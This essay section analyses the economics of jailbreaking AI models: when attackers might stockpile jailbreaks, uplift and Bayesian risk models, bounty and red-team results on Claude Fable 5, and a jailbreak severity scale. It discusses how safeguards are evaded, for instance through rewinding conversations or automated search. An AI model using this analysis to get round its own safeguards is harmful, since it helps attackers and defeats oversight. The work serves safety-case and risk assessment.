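Using a jailbreak, like using a zero-day, can destroy it, because each use gives the developer a chance to notice the method and block it. Fortune (2016) reported that one exploit broker offered researchers a possible quarterly bonus for staying silent, since an exploit becomes useless once the software's maker can fix the flaw. Someone with a strong jailbreak might likewise keep it secret until a more capable model comes out.

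*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes this argument with a small model. The chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months. The value of a working jailbreak grows by one unit each time models' capabilities double, which takes *τ* months. If using it today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting *Δ* months is

*U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)*

This is highest when

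*Δ = h / ln 2 − τ*

or at zero if that is negative. The essay sets *τ* at 4.3 months, from a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. A jailbreak with a half-life of less than three months is then worth using at once. With a half-life of six months, the holder should wait a little over four months and can expect about 22% more value. With a year, the best wait is 13 months and the expected value almost doubles.

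The conclusion depends almost entirely on the half-life of jailbreaks, and nobody has published a measurement of it. The nearest evidence is about software exploits. Half of those in RAND's data survived for more than five years before someone else disclosed the flaw, which is long enough for stockpiling them to make sense. AISI's record of finding universal jailbreaks suggests that some people have the skills to stockpile those too.

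But a jailbreak probably stops working much sooner than an exploit. A flaw can remain in old code until somebody finds it, while a jailbreak has to keep working as the developer changes the model and, as with GPT-5.5, updates the safeguards. The calculation also assumes the jailbreak is used once, but its owner might use it for a few inconspicuous requests now and still have it later. Criminals who need money this month won't wait 13 months for a better return. Even by the essay's account, very common jailbreaks sometimes work on new models, which leaves little reason to save a rare one.

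The essay also suggests that some capable groups have not tried jailbreaks because models were too weak to help them. This explanation is less plausible now that a model has taken over a hardened network for $168, and any such groups have much less reason to avoid jailbreaks.

Withholding an attack for later use seems plausible for a state agency or a rich criminal group, which can wait, and unlikely for a novice. No market data supports either guess. If attackers do withhold, the attacks that developers see make their safeguards look stronger than they are. The error is worst just after the release of a much better model, when several holders may decide to use their attacks at once. A developer whose safety case covers well-funded attackers shouldn't treat a lack of public jailbreaks as evidence that jailbreaks are expensive.

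### Should a developer buy jailbreaks?

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to get a real price for jailbreaks. In their example, a hypothetical developer rewards people who report jailbreaks, and also buys jailbreaks on black markets when a novice with less than $30,000 could afford them. The red team can keep looking for offers throughout the model's release.

Buying a jailbreak would give the developer a price for a method it has tested, which an advertisement can't provide. If a working jailbreak costs $5,000, the claim that novices can't afford to evade the safeguards is false, no matter how many hours the red team spent. The developer can then block the method for every other buyer too. It needs only one copy, so it doesn't have to outbid anyone for exclusive rights.

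Finding nothing for sale would be much weaker evidence, because sellers may deal only with people they know or may be saving their jailbreaks for a better model. FAR.AI's dollar figures are a tester's search costs, not market prices, but they suggest that prices could be low, as do AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5. Someone who can find a jailbreak with about $1,500 of work could sell it for far less than $30,000 and still make a good profit.

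If sellers learn that an AI developer will reliably pay up to $30,000 for a jailbreak, more people will look for jailbreaks, and nothing stops them from selling copies to criminals before the developer blocks the method. The developer may also pay for many jailbreaks that don't work. If each jailbreak were priced at $5,000 and 80% of sellers were rippers, as in Herley and Florêncio's card example, the developer would spend $25,000 on average to get one that works. Sellers who keep seeing their methods blocked soon after a sale might also stop dealing with strangers, and the developer could then no longer observe the market.

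A generous legal reward avoids some of this. Someone who could get $5,000 from criminals would usually prefer $20,000 from the developer, with no risk of arrest. Rewards also make it riskier to hold back a jailbreak, since another person may claim the money first. They won't attract sellers who can't reveal their identity or who make more by selling many copies. The black-market purchases are meant to reach those sellers. It would be sensible to rely mainly on rewards and buy only occasionally, through people legally permitted to do so. Even a few purchases a year would be more informative than a large collection of asking prices.

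### A labour estimate with honest error bars

Until better price data are available, developers have to work with wide ranges. If a developer thinks an attack would take 40 to 400 hours of skilled labour at $50 to $300 an hour, its estimate of the labour cost runs from $2,000 to $120,000, a 60-fold difference.

This exaggerates the uncertainty if the two errors have nothing to do with each other, because an attack is unlikely to need both the most hours and the highest wage. Treat each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, where going from 40 to 80 hours counts as much as going from 200 to 400. The middle values are then about 126 hours and $122 an hour, which give $15,500. The hours could be off by a factor of √10, or 3.16, in either direction, and the wage by a factor of √6, or 2.45. Independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

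*√[(ln 3.16)² + (ln 2.45)²] ≈ 1.46*

Since *e*^1.46 is about 4.3, the 90% interval for the cost runs from $15,500 / 4.3 to $15,500 × 4.3, or about $3,600 to $67,000. The labour has roughly a 77% chance of costing less than the $30,000 available to Clymer and colleagues' novice.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. The developer might imagine a well-paid professional of average ability when the real attacker is a brilliant student with no income. The student needs fewer hours, and each hour is cheaper, so both estimates are too high and the errors multiply. If the errors always moved together like this, the interval would return to $2,000 to $120,000. The table gives some cases in between.

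| Assumption | 90% interval for labour cost |
|---|---|
| Errors in hours and wage move together completely | $2,000 to $120,000 |
| They tend to move together (correlation of 0.5) | $2,600 to $92,000 |
| They are independent | $3,600 to $67,000 |
| They tend to offset each other (correlation of −0.5) | $5,400 to $44,000 |
| The wage is known to be $122 | $4,900 to $49,000 |
| The hours are known to be 126 | $6,300 to $38,000 |

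When an attacker hires help at market rates, misjudging the hacker's skill may affect the total cost estimate less, because a better hacker works faster but charges more. A developer can't count on this offset for someone who works alone, or for a gang that shares its profits and pays no hourly wage.

A mistake about the attacker's skill also affects the estimate for every step of an attack. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with the labour cost estimated above. If the errors in the four estimates were independent, some would cancel out, and the top of the interval for the total would be only about five times the bottom. But if the attacker is faster than the developer assumed, the estimate for every step is too high and none of the errors cancel. The top of the interval is still more than 18 times the bottom, however carefully the developer estimated each step.

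The last two rows of the table show that knowing the hours would narrow the interval more than knowing the wage, which suggests that money for better evidence is best spent on measuring hours. A developer can do this by timing people of different skill levels on the same task. Criminal wages would still be uncertain, but with the hours fixed at 126, the top of the interval is about six times the bottom.

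## Turning costs into a risk estimate

A developer who knows that an attack takes about 126 hours of skilled labour, and that evading the safeguards adds a few hours, may still not know whether to release the model. The decision also depends on how many people would attempt the attack, how long they would persist, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. Clymer and colleagues combine these quantities in an uplift model, a set of formulas for the expected damage that a released AI model adds each year. AISI, where several of them work, says the uplift model links safeguard tests to estimates of overall risk.

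### The formulas

The uplift model measures effort in time. It needs these inputs:

- *a*, the number of attempts per year
- *D*, the average damage from a successful attempt
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest
- *p₀(t)*, the chance that an attacker who invests time *t* succeeds without AI
- *p₁(t)*, the same chance with the unguarded model
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day with the unguarded model
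- *E(r)*, the total time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests

The red team's evasion cost curves supply *E(r)*. Experts on the threat estimate everything else, using capability tests for *p₁* and *Q*.

The chance of success with the safeguarded model, *p₂*, follows from

*p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)*

An attacker who makes three requests a day to the unguarded model needs 30 days to make 90 requests. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 30 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 30 without safeguards.

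Expected yearly damage without AI is

*R₀ = a·D·∫ p₀(t)·f(t) dt*

and with the safeguarded model it is

*R₂ = a·D·∫ p₂(t)·f(t) dt*

The integral averages the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. The uplift is the difference between the two:

*U = R₂ − R₀*

Clymer and colleagues' paper uses the unguarded curve, *p₁*, in its formula for *R₀*. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper defines *R₀* as the risk with no AI assistant deployed. The printed formula would make safeguards look implausibly good. In the example below, it would imply that releasing the safeguarded model prevents $20 million of damage a year.

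### An invented example

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack that would cause $100 million of damage. Of these, 60% are willing to invest 30 days, 30% will invest 90 days and 10% will invest 180. Without AI, their chances of success are 0, 1% and 3%, so the average chance is

*0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.6%*

Ten attempts at 0.6% and $100 million each give an expected $6 million of damage a year.

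With the unguarded model, the chance of success is 0.3% after 15 days, 1% after 30, 2% after 45, 5% after 90 and 12% after 180. Expected damage rises to $33 million. If evading the safeguards doubles the time needed, people with 30, 90 and 180 days make only 15, 45 and 90 days' progress, and expected damage is $12.8 million. The table includes some other cases, estimated by linear interpolation between the known points.

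| Case | Chance of success at 30, 90 and 180 days | Expected yearly damage | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0%, 1%, 3% | $6.0m | – |
| Unguarded model | 1%, 5%, 12% | $33.0m | $27.0m |
| Evasion adds a tenth to the time | 0.9%, 4.5%, 10.7% | $29.3m | $23.3m |
| Evasion doubles the time | 0.3%, 2%, 5% | $12.8m | $6.8m |
| Evasion triples the time | 0.2%, 1%, 3% | $7.2m | $1.2m |
| Evasion takes one day in total | 1%, 4.9%, 11.9% | $32.4m | $26.4m |
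| Evasion takes 15 days in total | 0.3%, 4%, 10.8% | $24.6m | $18.6m |

The last two rows represent the search for a universal jailbreak. A 15-day search uses up half of the least patient attackers' time but only a twelfth of the time of the most patient, who are the most likely to succeed. AISI's experts needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5. If attackers needed a full day, the safeguards in this example would prevent only $0.6 million of the $27 million in damage that the unguarded model adds. To bring the added damage below $10 million, the search would have to take about 40 days.

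Attackers also differ in how long evasion takes them, and using the average time can understate the risk. Suppose half of them get past the safeguards at once and the other half need three times as long for the whole attack. The first half have the success rates of the unguarded model, so the expected damage is the average of $33 million and $7.2 million, about $20 million. An estimate based on the average time, which is double the time without safeguards, would be $12.8 million.

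The formula for *p₂* can also give impossible results. If safeguards made the attack ten times slower, the formula would put expected damage at $1.3 million, less than with no AI. Attackers would instead stop using the model and go back to their old methods, so a developer should use *p₀* whenever it is higher than *p₂*.

### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They accept that some are false, but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

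The estimate depends most on the assumption that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attack takes. An attacker with money can buy a jailbreak instead of searching for one. If $1,500 replaces 30 days of searching, evasion takes almost no time and expected damage is close to the $33 million expected without safeguards. The red team's cash budget only partly accounts for this, because the testers may not find the sellers that an attacker would. The assumption can also make the estimate too high, because a novice who fears being reported to the police, for example, may never start.

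The estimate also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, but under the economics of crime, an attack attracts more people when it becomes cheaper or more likely to succeed. If the release doubled the attempts in the example from 10 to 20, expected damage with safeguards that double the time would be $25.6 million. The AI model would then add $19.6 million in expected damage, nearly three times the original $6.8 million. If it also helped attackers reach richer targets, *D* would rise as well.

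The uplift model also treats attempts as independent. Dependence alone doesn't change the expected damage, but it can make a very bad year more likely. With safeguards that double the time, an attempt has a 1.28% chance of success on average. If the ten attempts are independent, there is a 12% chance of at least one success in a year, and less than a 1% chance of two or more. If they all succeed or fail together, there is a 1.28% chance of losing $1 billion. The expected damage is $12.8 million a year in both cases, but a government deciding how much harm to tolerate would probably not treat them as equal.

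Attackers who share a jailbreak raise the average too. If there is a 20% chance that someone publishes one at the start of the year and the developer never fixes it, expected damage is

*0.8 × $12.8m + 0.2 × $33m = $16.8m*

Another assumption is that attackers send the safeguarded model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send the unguarded one. They might instead send the blocked questions to an open-weight model and use the safeguarded one for the rest, which would shorten the delay. The uplift model also fixes the number of answers an attacker can use per day. Like the red team's update schedule, this suits slow projects better than hacking agents.

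Finally, it assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against AISI's hardened network took 15.4 hours. An uplift model that counted only attempts lasting two weeks or more would leave out an attack like that.

### A sudden universal jailbreak

A risk estimate made before release can become outdated within hours if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate attackers who start at random times and safeguards that stop working on a chosen day. Attackers who are partway through an attack on that day keep their progress and continue at the speed the unguarded model allows.

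In the invented example with doubled time, an attacker who has worked for 90 days has a 2% chance of success, the same as after 45 days with the unguarded model. If a jailbreak appears and the attacker continues for another 90 days, they get as far as someone who has had the unguarded model for 135 days, and their chance is 8.5%. It would have been 5% if the safeguards had held. (The paper's pseudocode seems to count the earlier 2% twice, so anyone reusing it should check that step.)

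Risk rises gradually because most attackers still have work to do. If every attack succeeds or fails on its last day, expected damage in the example changes like this:

| Days since the jailbreak | Expected damage, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | $12.8m |
| 15 | $17.0m |
| 30 | $21.2m |
| 60 | $25.3m |
| 90 | $29.5m |
| 180 | $33.0m |

A developer with a limit of $25 million a year would have about 58 days to respond. With a limit of $20 million, it would have 26 days.

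In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access, so it would act in time. They describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary. The three-month result depends on the inputs they chose and shouldn't be taken as typical.

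The interval exists only because the attack takes time. If an attack takes two days, the risk reaches its new level two days after the jailbreak appears. In a month, one attacker could make 46 consecutive 15.4-hour runs. Even a developer that updates its safeguards every 24 hours might be too late to stop the first run.

With the example's damage and success rates but no delay, a month without working safeguards would add about $1.7 million of expected damage, which might be tolerable. But fast attacks are easy to repeat, and if attackers made ten times as many attempts that month, the extra damage would be about $26 million. A developer worried about fast attacks could either assume that a jailbreak already exists and use the unguarded curve, or show that its monitoring stops attacks within hours.

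### How the estimate supports the safety case

The top claim in Clymer and colleagues' safety case is that the AI assistant doesn't raise a given class of risk above a threshold. To set that threshold, the developer converts the verbal risk levels in its safety framework into numbers. Safeguards then have to reduce the risk from a "high" risk model to the level that a less capable model would pose without safeguards.

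Three claims support the top-level one. The model can increase the risk only by helping novices along one route to harm, it stays below the threshold on that route while the safeguards and procedures are in place, and the developer will keep them in place. The second claim depends on the current estimate, a cautious forecast for the next month, and the promise to correct problems within that month.

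Much of this depends on expert judgement. The red team measures evasion time, but "expert assessment" is the only evidence listed for the claim that the inputs and the six assumptions are conservative. The claim that no other route to harm matters also relies on experts' reading of capability tests. A reviewer could accept all of the red team's measurements and still reject the safety case because they think *a* should be 100 instead of 10.

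The formulas can also account for better defences. If hospitals and power companies halved the damage from a successful attack, expected damage in the example would fall from $12.8 million to $6.4 million, close to the original level without AI. But those defences would have reduced the damage without the release too, so a developer should count the benefit only if the release helped bring them about.

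### Modelling an attack step by step

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 report led by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, lets AI change more than the time an attack takes. It estimates yearly damage as

*attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success*

AI can affect all four factors, and the effects multiply. If AI raised each factor by half, their product would be about five times as high.

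The report covers nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing to espionage by a leading state. Its most detailed one is ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Without AI, the researchers assume ten criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year. The chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, including 60% for getting in, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges and 65% for moving through the network. With the remaining steps, the product is 6.4%. A success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total is

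*10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8m ≈ $102m a year*

The researchers checked this against known ransom payments. By their figures, each ten-person group would collect about $2.1 million a year. If everyone they count in this trade earned at the same rate, ransoms would total around $600 million, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The two totals agree only roughly, but the check could have exposed a tenfold error.

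To add AI, they use a Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities in which arrows show which ones affect which others. Each quantity has a range of possible values that depends on the quantities pointing to it. Here the starting point is a model's score on a benchmark, *B*, and the chance of completing the whole attack is

*P(success) = ∏ P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)*

where *sᵢ* means that the attacker completes step *i*. Each chance assumes that the attacker has completed the step before and has a model with that score.

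The scores come from Cybench and from BountyBench, which uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes. Neither benchmark fits every step. For example, the researchers linked ransom size to Cybench because its cryptography tasks indicate how well a model could encrypt files, but they doubt that either benchmark has much to do with what victims pay.

They also had to convert each score into the hardest task a model could do. The best agent on BountyBench solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The network treated it as able to solve the easiest 14 and nothing harder. A developer with full test results would lose a lot of information in this conversion.

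### What the experts estimated

No data connect a benchmark score with the number of ransomware attacks, so the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor and each of five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

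The results suggested that the best AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and weaker attackers did not consistently gain more than stronger ones. The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts' answers indicated that AI tools might hinder skilled groups. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which lowered the averages, so the fall is at least partly a product of the method.

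Human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of completing a step, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI tasks got harder. Experts should have given wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

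Their discussion suggests what a cost estimate can miss. Some argued that AI could do the slowest technical work and so allow many more attacks. Others replied that the hard part of getting into ransomware is persuading a gang to accept you (one gang had asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit), and that more attacks attract more police attention. If the sceptics are right, a model could cut the technical cost to almost nothing without adding many attackers.

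The simulated experts were a reasonable substitute for human experts in estimating the chance of completing each step, with an average difference of less than 6%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, and in some cases the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated ones. The eight scenarios that relied on simulated experts may therefore understate the risk.

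The simulated estimates are still very uncertain. For ransomware against smaller firms, with the AI of late 2025, they were:

| Quantity | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.28m | $0.70m | $1.84m |
| Total yearly damage | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn |

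The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom, compared with 60 times for labour cost in the previous section. For an AI that could do every benchmark task, the most likely total damage roughly doubles to $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two damage ranges overlap so much that the figures are weak evidence about the size of the increase. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

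That higher level of ability was hypothetical in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview has since completed all of Cybench, so the network can't use that benchmark to distinguish it from a stronger model. The researchers would need harder tests, such as cyber ranges, and new expert estimates to go with them.

The network also leaves out how people react. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, warns that attackers keep adapting to new defences, which quickly makes models built on past data obsolete, and that attacks can spread from one system to others. A profitable attack would probably attract more criminals and also lead victims to spend more on security. Asking experts directly for the total damage would let them account for these reactions. But the experts might be picturing different attacks, and nobody could tell which part of the estimate they disagreed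 about. Using both methods and investigating any large gap between their results seems better than relying on one alone.

For a release decision, the biggest omission is safeguards, because the network's estimates are for attackers with full access to the AI. The researchers suggest multiplying these estimates by the chance that an attacker gets such access, which Clymer and colleagues' formulas can help estimate. In the invented example, doubling the time cuts the damage added by the model from $27 million to $6.8 million, the same effect as giving only a quarter of the attackers full access.

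### Stating the uncertainty

The December 2025 report produces its ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. All the values in a draw come from the same expert, because one person's errors may be correlated, as in the labour estimate. According to the companion paper, a business framework called FAIR already uses such simulations to express cyber risk as an expected loss in dollars.

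An expected loss can obscure rare disasters, which experts find hard to estimate. The researchers note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that damage exceeds a given sum. In the invented example, if attempts are independent and the time is doubled, a developer could report a 12% chance of losing at least $100 million in a year, alongside the expected loss of $12.8 million.

A sensitivity test shows which inputs deserve more work. In the same example, the damage added by the model rises from $6.8 million to $13.6 million if the number of attempts doubles, both with and without AI. It rises to $9.2 million if the attackers are more patient, with 40% investing 30 days, 40% investing 90 and 20% investing 180, and to $13.5 million if evasion increases the time by only half instead of doubling it.

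But changing one input at a time can miss the effect of combinations. With twice the attempts and the shorter evasion time together, the model adds $27 million, four times the original estimate. The December 2025 report tested how much the whole range of possible damage would change if one factor were known. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty in any scenario, so better data on one factor, such as ransom payments, wouldn't reduce it much.

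Conservative values are simpler. If the added damage stays below the threshold even when every input errs towards higher risk, nobody needs to agree on the exact figures. But the inputs are multiplied together, so their safety margins compound. If a developer adjusts four inputs, each by enough to raise the added damage by half, the estimate goes from $6.8 million to about $34 million, which is more than the best estimate for the unguarded model.

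Correlation between the errors matters here too. Suppose a developer sets four equally uncertain factors at values that each have a 5% chance of being too low. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the product of the four has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being too low. If the errors are perfectly correlated, that chance is still 5%. The developer usually won't know whether the procedure is extremely cautious or only moderately so.

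Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. Repeated false alarms could also teach staff to ignore the estimate, which would be dangerous if a real jailbreak appeared. A developer can limit this problem by using best estimates and honest ranges for the inputs, then applying caution once, to the result. For example, it could require that the chance of exceeding the threshold be below 5%. It would still have to justify its assumption about how the errors are related, but reviewers could see how much caution it had applied.

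## An estimate tested by events: Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that outside testers had spent about 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Three days later, the US government restricted access to the model because of a reported jailbreak.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a program screens Fable 5's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. If the classifier blocks a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it instead.

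### From release to return

Soon after the launch, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past the safeguards. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that the claims covered hacking and chemistry. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Meanwhile, the government had learned of a separate report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws.

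On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. By its account, the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

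The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June (also reported in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers regained access the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report over 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

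### The dispute about severity

The government explained little in public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. CNAS reports that the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". According to CyberScoop, the reasoning was that if researchers in the US could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, summarising a WIRED article, says that before Fable 5 returned, officials wanted an assurance that nobody could bypass its safeguards. If that is accurate, they were asking for something that both Anthropic and CNAS consider unachievable at present.

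Anthropic considered the finding minor. On 12 June it said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On 30 June it added that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write this code.

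Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, went further. Anthropic had shown her the research paper privately, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she denies that the researchers bypassed the safeguards at all. They had used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one request but carried out another to repair the code, and the researchers needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris regards this as everyday defensive work, and she predicted that any attempt to block it would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic did manage to block it, but the extra false alarms suggest her prediction was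 right.

The two sides were arguing about different quantities. The government was concerned with *E*, the cost of evading the safeguards, which seemed low. Anthropic and Moussouris were concerned with *A*, the cost of the attacker's best alternative, which was also low because weaker models could do the same job. If *A* is low enough, a low *E* doesn't matter, so Anthropic and Moussouris have the better argument about the flaws in the report.

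The researchers chose the flaws, and weaker models could find them too, so the results don't show whether the technique would have worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it describes covers only the examples in the report. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were very strong. That is reassuring about the safeguards in general, though the account comes from Anthropic, whose own product was being tested.

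### What the 1,000 hours had shown

Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from the number of attempts the public bounty had received by 5 June, about 100,000, at an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Participants in that bounty attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, while a smaller private bounty tested Fable 5 itself.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
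| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step agent work |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | A working exploit for a Firefox flaw |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5's classifiers, probably on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |

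By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak supports the claim that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average, or $83,000 at $250 an hour. If each of the private bounty's 2,000 submissions took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, they total only 20 hours, and the lower bound falls to about seven hours, or $1,700. The submissions may have taken longer, but Anthropic doesn't report how many hours they took.

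The estimate also depends on what counts as success. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks. AISI's experts needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, but that didn't count as universal. Even after two more days, they couldn't reliably get the model through long tasks. The safeguards would therefore have been a serious obstacle to an attacker who wanted a hacking agent, though they might have delayed one who only wanted advice by just a few hours. AISI warned against comparing these times with its tests of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

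The headline claim also doesn't cover Trajectory Labs' five days of work. If one person worked eight hours a day at $250 an hour, adapting the method cost $10,000, the whole budget RAND assigns to an individual professional hacker. But the result was a working browser exploit, and the attacker wouldn't have needed a universal jailbreak to get it.

The bounty's rules made the safeguards look stronger in two ways. Participants had no programming access to the model, so they couldn't run large automated searches, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated tester, which could rewind, completed 5% of a set of short tasks with Fable 5 and 57% with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

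Incentives may also have mattered. People who are paid only for success tend to stop when success looks unlikely, and Anthropic moved the private bounty to hourly pay partly to keep participants engaged. A criminal who expects to profit from the model has a reason to continue. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic said at launch that it expected such people to try to get around its safeguards.

The chance that someone finds a universal jailbreak also depends on how many people try. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a million of 200 million users spent ten hours looking for a universal jailbreak, those 200 people would spend 2,000 hours in total, twice the hours spent in the public bounty. If finding one takes 1,000 hours on average, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them would succeed.

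As far as is known, though, events did not contradict the bounty result. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and FAR.AI's automated search that summer didn't find one either. A narrow finding led to the suspension, and the 1,000 hours were never meant to rule out findings of that kind. Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive. Hours of searching without finding a universal jailbreak are evidence about expense. The company also needed evidence that narrow jailbreaks would do little harm, and it had no agreed way to present that evidence to the government.

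### Scoring a jailbreak

In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below.

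Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. The table's last column relates each axis to the attacker's costs, a link Anthropic does not make itself.

| Axis | What raises the score | Related cost |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | Savings over the baseline, especially in expert labour |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more targets and tasks | Setup cost per attack, because more attacks share it |
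| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes less work and less skill with AI models | Hours of labour and number of attempts |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | Setup cost of getting a jailbreak |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may then raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, if combining it with other jailbreaks makes it worse, or if it has already revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software.

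Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents a constant multiple, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. If one jailbreak is twice as useful as another and twice as many people can get it, the harm could be four times as great. But a sum, unlike a product, doesn't become zero when one of its terms is zero. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if the capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Without this rule, a well-known and easy technique that gave attackers nothing new could get a high score.

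Anthropic illustrates the role of the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbroken model that finds it today provides no gain, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The level therefore drops to CJS-0, even though the model does essentially the same thing in both cases. The rule against lowering a level evidently applies within one assessment, so a later assessment can come out lower.

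The jailbreak's rating in the Amazon report would depend almost entirely on capability gain under this scale. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same work, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easily others could repeat it. If the technique also unlocked something that only Mythos 5 can do, its ease of use would raise the level. With the scale, the two sides would have seen what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed the missing test to resolve it.

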